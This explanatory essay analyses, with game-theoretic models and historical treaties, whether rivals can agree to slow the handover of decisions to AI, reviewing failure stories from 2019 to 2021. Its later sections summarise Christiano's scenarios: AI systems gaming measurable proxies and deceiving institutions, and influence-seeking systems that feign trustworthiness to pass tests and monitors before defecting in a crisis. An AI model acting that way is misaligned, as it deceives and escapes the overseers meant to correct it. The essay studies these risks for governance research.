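# Can Firms and States Agree to Slow the Handover to AI? What the Failure Accounts of 2019 to 2021 Assumed

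## What it takes for rivals to agree to hold back

Delegation to AI means handing AI systems decisions that people used to make, such as whom to lend to, what to build or when to fire a weapon, with less and less human review. Each step can save a company money or make an army faster. Some researchers worry that together these steps lead to a world humans no longer control. If they are right, everyone would be safer with people in charge of the important decisions, so firms and states share an interest in holding back. They might still not agree to do so. Much depends on their coordination capacity, meaning their ability to reach and keep an agreement that limits them all.

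Four accounts from 2019 to 2021 depend on whether rivals can agree to hold back. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, February 2019) argues that AI can do harm through the incentives it creates, even when nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions. In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), AI systems pull institutions toward goals that are easy to measure, and some systems come to seek influence of their own. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes companies that automate because their competitors do, until people can no longer stop them. Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), in which regulation and treaties work for a while before the mechanisms for detecting trouble break down. These accounts are multipolar, meaning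 they involve several powerful actors or AI systems, none of which dominates the rest.

### Obedient systems, competing owners

The problem might remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. Christiano's post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition covers motive but not skill, so a system that buys apples for an owner who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought the owner wanted apples. This property is now usually called intent alignment.

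Intent alignment concerns one system serving one operator. Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), call this single/single delegation and doubt that it would last. Outsiders will want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, while other research groups try to reproduce what it can do. Many people would then be delegating to many systems. A system that faithfully serves its own company will help that company compete, and if competition is what displaces human review, that help will make the displacement happen faster.

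Critch and Krueger also describe a more hopeful view, in which people manage the many-sided version of the problem by ordinary political means. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Anyone who expects failure with AI therefore needs to explain why rivals would not manage something similar again.

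Rivals usually hesitate to hold back because of what they would lose. The alignment tax is the performance, speed or money that an owner gives up to keep an AI system aligned or supervised. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano thought researchers could reduce the tax or people could find ways to bear it, including agreements under which a whole group does so. A firm that bears the tax alone is at a disadvantage to its competitor, but neither gains on the other if both bear it.

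### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep human review of their AI systems' decisions or to drop it. The table shows each firm's payoff, with Firm A's first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A drops review | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B keeps review, Firm A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If Firm B drops review, Firm A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. So Firm A does better by dropping review whatever Firm B does. Firm B can reason the same way, so both drop review and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also the simplest example of a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers its safety or oversight because the others do.

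Trust does not help in this game. Suppose Firm A thinks Firm B will keep review with probability *q*. On average, Firm A then gets 3*q* if it keeps review and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1 if it drops review. Dropping review is better by exactly 1, however much Firm A trusts Firm B.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a table of this form for AI companies deciding how much to invest in safety, with letters instead of numbers for the payoffs. This was sensible, because changing one payoff can change what kind of game it is.

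The payoff of 4 assumes that a firm which drops review alone gets the whole advantage and suffers little of the damage. But if the damage also reaches that firm, for example through an accident in its own operations, its payoff might fall from 4 to 2. Keeping review would then yield 3 and dropping it 2 if the other firm keeps review. If the other firm drops it, dropping is still better, by 1 to 0. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both firms keep review and one where both drop it, and both firms prefer the first. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or only rabbits alone. Each firm's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If a firm believes the other will keep review with probability *q*, it can expect 3*q* from keeping review and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from dropping it, so it should keep review if *q* is above one half.

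Writers still disagree about which of these games describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that an economy that pauses alone to improve safety loses security relative to a rival that keeps racing. The 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when that label stops applying to a much larger decision, whether to build superintelligence at all. In its model, the winner of the race either controls the superintelligence and gains a prize of size *W*, or fails to control it and both sides suffer a loss of size *D*. Racing against a rival that has paused is worth it only if the chance of failure is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the loss is nine times as large as the prize, the threshold is 10 percent, and above that the game is a stag hunt. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to come second, although fear of coming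 second is the reason people most often give for racing.

How the harm accumulates also matters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models two players who can each launch a process in which AI systems improve themselves, with some expected damage to both players. If a second launch adds to the damage from the first, the game can be a prisoner's dilemma. If the first launch does all the damage, and that damage is large enough, the game becomes a stag hunt.

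Shared harm makes an agreement possible, but only among parties who believe the others will keep it. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a player who waits does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go ahead. A firm in the two-firm table is in roughly this position when it is sure its competitor will drop review. Even in the stag hunt, that firm does better by dropping review too.

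Observers cannot tell which game rivals are in by watching them race, because both firms drop review in the prisoner's dilemma and may also drop it in the stag hunt if neither trusts the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI developers are plainly going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even if they care only about themselves.

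### Fines and repeated dealings

Suppose the payoff for dropping review alone is again 4, but an enforcer fines any firm that drops review 2 with probability *p*. A firm that drops review alone can then expect 4 − 2*p*, against 3 if both firms keep it. Restraint by both is stable only if 3 is at least as large as 4 − 2*p*, so *p* must be at least one half.

A fine works differently from shared harm. Whatever the other firm does, a firm gains exactly 1 by dropping review, and the fine reduces that gain by 2*p* on average. Once *p* is above one half, a firm does better to keep review even if it expects its competitor to cheat, so the firms need to trust the enforcer but not each other. With a fine of 4, any chance of paying above one in four would be enough, while a fine below 1 would fail even if it were certain.

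The value of *p* depends on whether someone notices that a firm has dropped review and whether someone is able and willing to punish it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count both among the conditions for a working norm. Verification, or checking that parties are keeping an agreement, is hard when the promise is vague. Askell and colleagues point out that if companies promise one another only to be responsible, outsiders and competitors may be unable to tell who has kept the promise. Human review seems especially exposed to this problem, because a firm can keep its reviewers on the payroll but give them only two seconds per decision.

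Rivals can also do some of the enforcing themselves if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each firm keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that keeps review can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that drops it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping review is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, even with the original payoffs and no fine. Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games tend to give overly pessimistic results. They also caution that if AI progress is very fast, the race may be more like a single round, because there is little time to respond to a betrayal. Firms also have to find out about a betrayal before they can retaliate, so verification is just as necessary as before.

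### Who holds back, and what stops them

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a firm that keeps review while its competitor drops it gets 0. Restraint by one party is a bad choice even where restraint by both is stable, and arguments about AI races often conflate the two cases. A 2023 essay in *Time* describes the common worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will shape the future. In *What failure looks like*, some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. In Christiano's 2021 story, no country can shut down the automated economy by itself without becoming militarily irrelevant. These claims may all be true, but they don't establish what would happen if the rivals stopped together. To conclude that nobody will stop because nobody can stop alone, one must also explain why the rivals cannot make or keep a deal.

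Firms and states differ in who can penalize them. Within a country, a legislature can pass a rule, and agencies and courts can enforce it on companies that never consented. States have no legitimate authority above them, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe, so a treaty has to rest on shared harm, retaliation, or penalties that the parties impose on one another. A strict national rule may also lead countries to compete for AI companies because, as Askell and colleagues note, these companies can generally relocate.

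States may also care more than companies do about relative position, which changes the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines each side's security as its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If each side in the stag hunt similarly counts half of its rival's payoff as a loss to itself, keeping review together is worth 1.5 to each, and dropping it together is worth 0.5. A side that drops review alone gets 2, and a side that keeps it alone gets −1. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though the side that drops review still suffers the harm. With these numbers, mutual restraint is stable only if each side counts less than a third of its rival's payoff as its own loss. A result about two companies under one government therefore does not carry over to the United States and China without a further claim about how much each minds the other's success.

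Failing to see a problem is different from seeing it and failing to agree. In a bargaining failure, rivals know they could make an agreement that all of them would prefer to the outcome they end up with. But Askell and colleagues allow that a company may "defect without intending to", because it did not foresee what underinvesting in safety would do. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how this can happen. In each round, two players who both act unsafely get a payoff of 2 each, while two who both act safely get 1 each. Judging by those payoffs alone, they would have nothing to negotiate. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster, and once that risk can climb past about 13 percent, both players do better over the whole race if they both play safe. Two players who underestimate the risk would race willingly, without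 either breaking faith with the other.

The failure accounts contain both kinds of trouble. *What failure looks like* says there will probably be no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, and in Critch's stories people agree only after the automated companies are too entrenched to stop. The same texts also describe worried people who see the danger but cannot act on it because they fear a competitor. Better measurement or a warning shot (a visible AI failure, serious but survivable) can correct a firm's estimate of what it stands to lose, but neither will restrain a firm that has the estimate right and still expects a payoff of 4 if it drops review and its rival does not.

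## February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe on incentives, norms and institutions

Before 2019, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In either case, they would look for a remedy by focusing on one person who could have prevented the harm, such as a criminal with bad motives or a careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, in which analysts study the incentives facing everyone involved. They assumed that in many situations, changing any one actor's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than what set off the snow.

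Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that changing people's behavior in a coordinated way is often the most effective policy, and sometimes the only effective one. They assume, without arguing for it, that one actor's restraint changes little. That assumption fits some races better than others. If two firms' AI systems have unrelated accidents, a firm that keeps human review while its rival drops it still prevents some of its own accidents. Its restraint achieves nothing only if the rival takes over its business, or if one careless firm is enough to cause a disaster that affects everyone.

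### Uber's emergency brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By their account, the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

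The official investigation supports only part of this. In May 2018 the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The stated reason for disabling the brake was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That reason is compatible with wanting to look good, but a test car that brakes hard at false alarms is also dangerous.

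The board's final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the article. It gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a cell phone. The contributing factors include Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight, but not competition. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

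So one person could probably have prevented this death or at least made it less likely. The structural argument applies better to the next crash. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Another operator, alone on the same repeated route, might easily have done the same. Herzberg was also not Uber's customer. Companies often compete to offer more safety when buyers want it for themselves, but a pedestrian isn't buying anything and so can't take her business elsewhere.

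Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect regulation and liability to handle such pressures, under rules that all actors know and accept, even if grudgingly. They say the biggest obstacle in practice tends to be that regulators lack resources and competence. They offer no evidence for this, and Arizona does not fit this claim well. In December 2016 California ordered Uber to stop testing self-driving cars in San Francisco until it had permits. *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Uber was trucking its cars to Arizona a day after the shutdown. GBH's *Arizona Governor Helped Make State Wild West for Driverless Cars* (2018) reported that Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had courted the company and mocked California's "more bureaucracy and more regulation". Arizona had chosen light rules to attract business, and a better-funded agency would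 not have changed that choice.

Still, strict rules did not drive the industry out of California. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator on board, according to the NTSB. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber tested there before the crash. It published some in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one. When Uber resumed testing that December, it used two operators per car. Arizona revoked Uber's permission to test, but by November 2019 it had not changed the rules for anyone else.

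The federal government could have set one rule for every state, but its road safety agency had only invited developers to submit safety reports, and 16 had done so. Uber broke no federal standard when it switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because no standard required cars to have it. The NTSB recommended making the reports mandatory and having the agency evaluate them. Domestic government has the advantage that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe only when officials have authority over all the competitors and want to use it.

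### Incentives and blame

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, attributes the Uber crash to a mixture of bad incentives and some incompetence. The post presents structure mainly as a perspective that people can take on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) is structural, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

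The post still identifies a group of risks with structural causes, including Christiano's failure stories, in which competent people with no bad intent hand over control to stay competitive. A footnote equates the avalanche idea with Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. In a later reply to a comment, the author called the classification mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. The point worth keeping was that malice, incompetence and incentives can each cause harm, often in combination.

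Critch's co-author Krueger (2023) kept the word "structural" in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* and applied it to most existential risk from AI. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the word suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger saw merit in the objection, but worried that people who avoid the structural framing will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives developers have to be less careful.

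Courts can assign blame and change incentives at the same time. A company that expects to pay damages for a death has a reason to leave the brake enabled, and so do its competitors if the same courts can hold them liable.

### Agreements without a higher authority

No court or agency has comparable power over rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, but thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did and this put it "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed".

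This position is conditional, which leaves room for agreement. A state that would rather hold back as long as its rivals do is in a stag hunt, and two such states could both refrain if each could tell what the other was doing. But Work allowed an exception. The NZ Herald quoted Work as saying that the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react. As weapons get faster, more decisions fall under that exception, so a country could hand over a great deal of authority without abandoning its policy.

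Zwetsloot and Dafoe name four requirements for collective norms and institutions. The parties must define the problem similarly enough, agree where to draw the lines, have the technical means to monitor those lines, and have enough political power to make punishment credible. An agreement can meet all four and still fail. Work's exception shows how hard it may be to agree on the lines, since both sides could fear accidents and still disagree about which decisions are too fast for a person.

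The article does not assess how well AI meets these requirements. Six months earlier, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, had made a rougher version of that assessment. This research agenda offers six conjectures about when states will cooperate on AI:

1. They see large gains from agreement or great danger without it.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what counts as compliance.
4. They can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
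5. They risk little if another party cheats.
6. They have little incentive to cheat themselves.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other domains on the last four. It might do better on the first if states came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence. In 2018 it seemed to do better on the second, because relations between China and the West were more cooperative than between rivals in other arms races. Dafoe also hoped that technical ideas might improve verification and reduce the danger from cheating.

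The same agenda is very optimistic about what institutions could do once they existed, though this optimism is not evidence that rivals can build them. Dafoe wrote that with the right institutions the world could radically reduce the extreme risks from AI and plausibly eliminate them. One of these risks is that competition wears away whatever people value, because each actor must repeatedly choose between its values and keeping up with its rivals.

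Dafoe considered four ways an international body might supply some of the missing authority. It could set safety standards, so everyone would at least know what compliance means. It could also rule on violations and authorize states to impose sanctions. A stronger body would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology directly. Great powers would have to give up the most under the last two, so they seem least likely to consent to those. By 2020 Dafoe thought any detailed plan for international control written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that planning was still useful because it would prepare experts whom leaders could call on when negotiations began.

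### Why the missile treaty held, and why it ended

Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw hope from two treaties. The first is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against each other's long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that each side would otherwise have had a reason to build more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

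Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such cooperation becomes possible when leaders realize that they share a danger. Historians describe more varied motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time, without a solid consensus on what arms control was for. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers also shared an interest in protecting their dominance from other threats, including the spread of nuclear weapons and restless allies. This loosens the first of the four requirements, because the two sides had to agree on limits but could have different reasons for wanting them.

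They also gave up something of limited value. The United States closed its one permitted site within months of activating it in October 1975, because it cost too much for the little protection it offered. In terms of Dafoe's sixth condition, the incentive to cheat was low. That incentive rose when President George W. Bush wanted defenses against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states". Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, just over 30 years after the signing. The treaty allowed withdrawal if extraordinary events had put a country's supreme interests at risk. AI is a harder case if governments expect large economic and military gains from the start.

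The treaty also did not restrict much of the arms race, and the technological race continued through the 1970s and 1980s. Cameron says the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while the two sides kept making the weapons faster and more accurate. An AI agreement that limited one easily counted thing, such as chips, might have a similar gap if developers could get more out of each chip.

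Monitoring was comparatively easy. The parties could watch launch sites and large radars by satellite, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that they promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide things from it. They could take suspicions to a standing commission. But neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, so the ban on developing certain systems applied only once those systems left the laboratory for field testing. Much of the AI activity that rivals might want to limit takes place indoors, on computers.

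Even when monitoring is technically possible, states may refuse to allow it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement creates a surplus *S* by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if the other side caught and punished it. Without discounting the future, an agreement can hold only if

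(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*)*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since its rival ends the deal after either a success or a detected failure. The right side is its expected gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *λ* is 0.2, *k* is 1 and *G* is 35. The agreement can then hold if the chance of detection is at least one half. If *G* rises to 55, detection has to be certain, and if *G* is any higher, no amount of monitoring is enough. A belief that the first country to build very advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage could make *G* very large.

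Inspections can raise *τ*, but inspectors may also learn where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman find that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for this reason. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The problem might be especially severe for AI, because an inspector who examined a system closely enough to establish what it could do might also learn how to copy it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that an agreement requires the means to monitor it, but they do not say whether limits on AI can be monitored. Researchers took up that question more fully in later years.

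Their choice of precedents also makes agreement look more common than it is. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare in history. Dafoe's earlier agenda had suggested studying failures as well, including the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

### The ozone treaty

The second precedent, the Montreal Protocol, has lasted longer and is more encouraging. It has been in force since 1989, and every member of the United Nations has joined. The parties limited named chemicals and had to report how much they produced and traded. Article 4 required them to ban imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so producers there would lose customers. In the two-firm game, the import ban is like reducing the payoff of 4 for the firm that drops review alone.

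Harm from AI, like damage to the ozone layer, can cross borders. But scientists could measure the ozone damage, whereas much of the worry about delegation concerns harm that has not happened yet. Manufacturers could also replace the banned chemicals, and no country expected those chemicals to decide a war. An AI agreement with a similar trade penalty would need to control something that outsiders could not easily make. Advanced chips are a plausible candidate, but banning their sale to outsiders would work only if all the main suppliers joined.

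### Regulators with competitors abroad

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat domestic regulation and international agreement as separate levels and consider the first easier. They do not argue that domestic regulators could withstand foreign competition. Dafoe had raised a version of this problem in 2018, when he asked whether countries that taxed AI companies to help displaced workers would drive investment away and start a race to the bottom on tax. A global tax system might prevent that, and so might the difficulty of relocating, if AI businesses depend on their location. Dafoe also expected governments to support national AI champions, and a government that does so may hesitate to slow them down.

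The self-driving car cases suggest that much depends on what a company loses by leaving. Uber could move its tests to Arizona in a day, but a company that wanted to test on California's roads had to accept California's permits. A large country could set rules for AI products sold within its borders, wherever their developers were based. Domestic and foreign companies would face the same rules in that market, though domestic companies might still be at a disadvantage abroad. The country could not use market access to constrain a foreign army, which does not need it.

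## March 2019: Christiano's proxy and influence-seeking stories

A month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Christiano published *What failure looks like*, two connected stories about a world in which AI systems run much of the economy and government. He thought a more gradual failure, with many systems already in wide use, was more likely than the popular picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and overpowers everyone.

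Both stories assume that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, though Christiano said in the comments that in his median outcome people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. In each story, people could still slow the handover to AI for a time, but they fail to do so. Christiano supports some of the reasons for this failure much better than others.

### Part I: chasing what is easy to measure

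Machine learning works largely by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. There is no such test for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. As AI improves, persuading Bob therefore gets easier much faster than informing him does.

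Institutions have the same trouble with their own goals, so they rely on measurable proxies. A police force tracks reported crime because it can't observe all crime, and investors judge a company by its profit. These proxies work reasonably well at first. Then AI systems find ways to improve the numbers without improving anything else. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Companies manipulate customers and capture regulators. When investors try to do good with their profits, their advisers only make them think they have succeeded. People may be richer, but they gradually lose any real say in where society is going.

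Police departments have already had a mild version of this problem without advanced AI. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that US departments use to track crime and that also affects officers' pay and promotion. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 percent. People could discover this error by asking the officers, but in Christiano's story they eventually lose the ability to make such checks.

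### Chances to stop

For a while, people in Part I notice when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and restrict the worst kinds of manipulation. Christiano argues that this stops working because the whole system becomes too complex for humans to reason about. Repairs then also require trial and error, so they too are optimized for a proxy. A regulator might, for instance, use AI to reduce manipulative advertising and judge the results by the number of complaints. Later, the AI systems' combined efforts work against any large reform.

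This argument has merit, but it assumes that people's ability to check AI systems will not keep up with the systems' complexity. One commenter expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the in-between world would be unstable. He expected that people with fairly well aligned systems would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose control altogether.

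A country could also limit the complexity itself, for example by keeping AI out of police decisions until people could check its work. The only reason Christiano gives why this would fail is that the country would fall behind others.

People might slow down together if they all recognized the failure, but Christiano thinks there may be no definite point at which they do. His reasons are that people really do get richer for a while, that the forces taking control away from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. These are good reasons to expect slow recognition, but governments can agree on limits without everyone recognizing the problem at once. Clarke notes that climate scientists reached a consensus that humans were contributing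 to global warming only in the 1990s. Governments still negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in that decade, though it did not solve the problem.

Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, because many people will have a vague sense that something is wrong. He says these movements generally won't be well directed, but gives no separate reason. The system's complexity might explain it, since voters who can't tell which AI systems are causing harm can't ask for the right fix. But slowing down requires less understanding than fixing the system does. For example, voters could demand that human officers approve every arrest without knowing how an automated police force hides its mistakes.

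### States that brake alone

In Part I, some states slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This is Christiano's most direct claim about competition between states, but he does not consider a joint halt by all the major ones.

Christiano supports the claim only by saying that appearing prosperous is one of the AI systems' goals. This explains why a state that slows down would look poor next to its rivals, but not how much poorer or weaker it would really be. Some of the difference would be real, since Christiano says that people do get richer for a while. The military claim may well be right too, because an army that can win a war has real strength and not just good statistics, but he doesn't defend it separately.

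How quickly a state falls behind depends on how fast the others are growing. Suppose two economies start at the same size. If one grows by 4 percent a year and the other slows to 2 percent, the second takes about 36 years to fall to half the size of the first. If AI raises the first economy's growth to 30 percent, this takes less than three years. Christiano expected rapid change. Clarke quotes him as once saying that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the US defense establishment fears that being even a few years behind China would make the country irrelevant.

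A critic later questioned whether competition would push institutions this hard, arguing that the largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, governments already regulate finance and health care heavily, and a richer society could tolerate more inefficiency. Christiano replied that he was assuming measurable goals would become easier to pursue, so organizations that pursued them would gain a growing share of resources. He was not assuming that competition would be stronger than it is today.

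The major states would have to see that they could gain from braking together before they could agree to do it, and the failing proxies do the most damage by obscuring that gain. Suppose two states would each get a payoff of 3 if both braked and 1 if both carried on, but their statistics overstate the value of carrying on by *g*. Each then expects 1 + *g* if both carry on, so a treaty looks worthwhile only while *g* is below 2. Above that, both governments think they are better off without a treaty, even though it would still make each of them better off by 2.

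As AI systems get better at producing good numbers, *g* rises. The best time to negotiate is therefore early, before the statistics have drifted far from the truth, but governments would then have to act on a forecast because little harm would have happened yet. Better inspections or penalties would not help if governments already believed they had no reason to sign.

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai described another way states might fail to hold back. Companies run by AI might merge very easily, because their AI systems could adopt the same goals and so avoid the disagreements that make large human organizations inefficient. Some countries might ban these mergers for safety, while others allowed them for a competitive advantage, until one AI system controlled a whole economy. Christiano thought this would worsen the failures in his own stories. Neither said why the countries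 could not agree on a common ban.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

The second story is about influence-seeking systems, which behave well in training and use because good behavior gains them power. Developers train AI by repeatedly adjusting a system and keeping the changes that improve its score. A system that seeks influence and understands the world well enough will also try to score well, because developers give more work to systems that do. Developers therefore can't tell from a high score whether a system shares their goals.

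Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and far fewer would match what its developers intend. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might get one with roughly the right goal before any system is sophisticated enough to pretend to have it. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

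At first these systems provide useful services and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually, society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave, because they may do better in the aftermath of a catastrophe than under existing rules. A war or a cyberattack sets off a few failures, and those cause others. Alternatively, there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders might issue an order one day and find that nothing obeys it.

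### Waiting for a warning shot

In this story, people generally understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it may be expensive unless researchers find a good technical solution. Christiano argues that they may therefore be unable to organize a response until they get a clear warning shot.

This could happen even if nobody had a competitor. Suppose a world government could spend 5 units to prevent a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 percent, so if experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, reasonable officials could disagree about it. A visible failure might help them settle on an estimate. Rival governments would have the same disagreement, and each would also worry about paying alone. Christiano describes the uncertainty and the expense, but no failed negotiation.

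He then points out that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Suppose there are 1,000 small AI failures a year. If operators catch 99 percent of them before they grow, the public sees ten serious failures. If they catch 99.9 percent, the public sees one. The operators have prevented real harm and improved the safety record, but they may have done nothing about the largest danger, which is systems that are waiting for a crisis, because those systems are not causing small failures.

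Selection can make this worse. Operators will replace systems that misbehave and give more responsibility to those that seem trustworthy, so the best strategy for an influence-seeking system is to seem trustworthy. Christiano adds that careless tests could backfire, because such a system would try hard to pass any test people set. Automated monitors may not solve the problem, since developers would probably train them in much the same way.

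The argument about missing warnings is plausible, but it is strongest if operators don't disclose small failures. If they had to publish all 999 failures they caught, outsiders could learn from them without waiting for serious harm. A company might not volunteer to do this, because a competitor that published nothing would look safer. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage and burden them much less than a halt. But full reporting might reveal little about a system that had not yet misbehaved.

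A warning also has to arrive while people can still act on it. Clarke suggests that if change is too slow, people may miss or ignore the warnings, and if it is too fast, the first warning may be fatal. Faster climate change, for example, might have persuaded governments to act sooner. Clarke is very uncertain which risk is greater for AI but leans toward thinking faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed. One remedy would be to set up, in advance, institutions that can respond, and publish clear predictions of what the early warnings would look like.

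### Paying to rely less on machines

People could also protect themselves by keeping the ability to run things without AI. Christiano says this would take an explicit, large-scale effort and might be very expensive. That seems right, since organizations would have to keep training people for work that machines normally do better. But an expense too great for one company may be worthwhile for all of them together.

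Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each decide whether to keep enough trained staff to run without AI in an emergency. Doing so costs a company 3 and reduces the expected damage from a cascade of failures by 1 for every company, including itself. A company that does this alone loses 2. If all ten do it, each avoids 10 in expected damage and gains 7 overall, so whether a company comes out ahead depends on how many others also pay. If the cost were 12 instead, even a perfectly enforced agreement among all ten would leave every company worse off. Christiano does not say whether the real cost would be more like 3 or 12, so the expense alone can't establish that people would fail to act.

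States might also reduce the danger by avoiding war. Christiano thinks an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably begin in a period of unusual vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. An agreement that prevented a war could therefore remove one of these triggers, even if it didn't cover AI.

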